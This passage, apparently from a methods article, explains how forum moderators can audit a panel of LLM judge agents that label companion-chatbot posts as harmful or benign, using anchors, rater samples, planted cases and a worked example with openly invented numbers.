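The last three terms are zero if each anchor's errors are unrelated to the panel's and to the other anchor's, which leaves only the variance of the panel's error. Suppose that variance is 4 and each anchor's error has variance 3. Using two anchors then gives the correct value of 4. Using only one gives 7, because the anchor's variance is added to the panel's.

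An operator could divide 20 raters at random into two groups of ten and use each group's average score as an anchor. Averaging would remove careless individual mistakes, but not a misunderstanding shared by both groups. For example, both might overreact to the word "secret", as the judges do, which would make their errors correlate with the panel's. Suppose this reaction accounts for 3 of the 4 units of the panel's error variance and is just as strong in both groups. The formula then gives 4 − 3 − 3 + 3 = 1, which leaves out the shared error. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a separate judge. The operator should also compare average scores, because covariance can't detect a constant bias.

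The evidence for the method comes from synthetic data, where its estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625. On real open-ended prompts, two model-based anchors from different families tended slightly to rank answers in opposite orders (correlation −0.21), so at least one was a poor measure of quality. For maths problems, the researchers also used two anchors to calculate a guaranteed limit on the panel's error. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise one would need about 100,000 pairs.

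### What can serve as an anchor for a disputed harm

An audit can compare a panel's answer to a maths problem with the correct answer. The companion-chatbot screenshot has no such answer, so the operator has to choose evidence that fits the question the label is meant to answer.

An operator can use ratings from a named group to answer a question such as "Would most adults who use companion chatbots say this breaks the rule?" The operator can sample the group at random and measure how divided it is. But the answer depends on the choice of group, and a different group may have an equal right to be consulted. A group can also be wrong about consequences. For example, most users might consider a message harmless even if it leads some of them to withdraw from their families.

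People affected by the harm may notice things that other raters miss. Someone who has received months of such messages can explain why a request for secrecy felt like a threat. However, those who volunteer may have had unusually bad or good experiences. Manipulation can also distort the judgement of the person it targets, so the woman in the example and her sister might give opposite accounts. The operator would then have to decide how to weigh them.

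Later evidence of injury, such as users losing contact with relatives, depends less on anyone's reading of the text. But it arrives slowly, and the forum may be unable to trace most posts to a person. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because people who are already isolated may use companion chatbots more. A message with no recorded injury isn't necessarily benign, since the rule may also prohibit manipulation that fails.

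Planted cases are posts that moderators write to have a clear correct label under the rule. They can test a suspected shared error directly, for example with a harmless message that contains "secret" and a harmful one that doesn't. They are inexpensive and need few raters, but they test only the mistakes someone has thought of and can't show how common an error is among real posts. If a language model writes them instead, the cases may leave out the same things the judges overlook.

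An audit is stronger when it uses both planted cases and human ratings of a random sample, because the two have different weaknesses. The ratings can measure how often a panel is wrong, and the planted cases can help explain why.

### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A forum runs seven agents with different roles on one base model and has them label 10,000 new posts about companion chatbots. The agents vote separately, and the forum stores every vote. All seven agents agree that 7,000 posts are benign and 1,500 are harmful, and they disagree about the other 1,500.

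The moderators first choose adults who use companion chatbots as the reference population. They then draw random samples of 300 unanimous "benign" posts, 300 unanimous "harmful" posts and 100 divided ones. Each post goes to 20 raters, who see the rule but not the panel's verdict. That makes 14,000 ratings, or 100 each for 140 people. For each post, a rater gives a response set, marking "harmful", "benign" or both as reasonable.

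Before seeing any results, the moderators defined a verdict as wrong if fewer than five of the 20 raters accept it. They defined an item as split if at least five raters accept each label, so neither verdict on a split item counts as wrong.

| Panel's vote | Posts | Sampled | Wrong verdicts | Split items | Right verdicts on clear items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous "benign" | 7,000 | 300 | 27 (9%) | 45 (15%) | 228 (76%) |
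| Unanimous "harmful" | 1,500 | 300 | 12 (4%) | 96 (32%) | 192 (64%) |
| Divided | 1,500 | 100 | 22 (22%) | 50 (50%) | 28 (28%) |

The operator multiplies the error rate in each row by the number of posts in that row, which gives an estimated 630 + 60 + 330 = 1,020 wrong verdicts, or 10.2% of all posts. The 95% interval is about 8% to 13%. Pooling the 700 sampled posts without weighting would give a lower figure, 8.7%, because the sample heavily over-represents unanimous "harmful" posts. If the forum had reviewed only divided votes, it would have found at most 330 of the wrong verdicts. Most of the others are harmful posts that all seven agents called benign.

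The panel was unanimous on an estimated 1,530 posts (1,050 + 480) where both labels are defensible. That is 18% of its unanimous verdicts, with an interval of about 15% to 21%. These verdicts aren't errors, but they show that a 7–0 vote doesn't prove a case is clear.

If the raters had had to choose one label for each of these posts, the measured error rate for unanimous "harmful" verdicts could have been anywhere from 4% to 36%, depending on how they resolved their doubts.

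The cut-off of five raters also causes some mistakes. If 10% of the population accepts a label, at least five of 20 raters will accept it about 4% of the time, which makes a clear item look split. If 40% accept it, fewer than five raters will do so about 5% of the time. The operator should repeat the calculation with cut-offs of four and six, and report whether the conclusions change.

To find a cause, the moderators read the 27 harmful posts that the panel unanimously called benign. In 19 of them, a chatbot asks the user to hide something but never uses the word "secret". The moderators then plant 20 new posts of this kind, and the panel calls 13 of them benign. They also plant 20 harmless posts that do contain the word, and the panel calls nine of them harmful. A rewritten prompt might fix this. Or, if swapping in a different base model changes the verdicts on these posts, the forum could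 add that model to the panel. Either way, the forum needs a new random sample to test the repair, because the moderators used the old sample to design it.

The split items need a different response. The audit estimates how many unanimous verdicts fall on disputed posts, but it identifies only the 141 such posts in the sample. If many of these involve romantic role-play, the moderators can clarify the rule for role-play or review such posts themselves.

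Even a careful random sample can miss a rare harm. If ten of the 7,000 unanimously "benign" posts contain a new form of manipulation, the sample of 300 has about a 65% chance of missing all ten. The forum therefore also needs a way for users to report posts and appeal labels. It should not count these reports in the error rate, but it can use them to plant new cases and to decide which kinds of post need their own sample next time.
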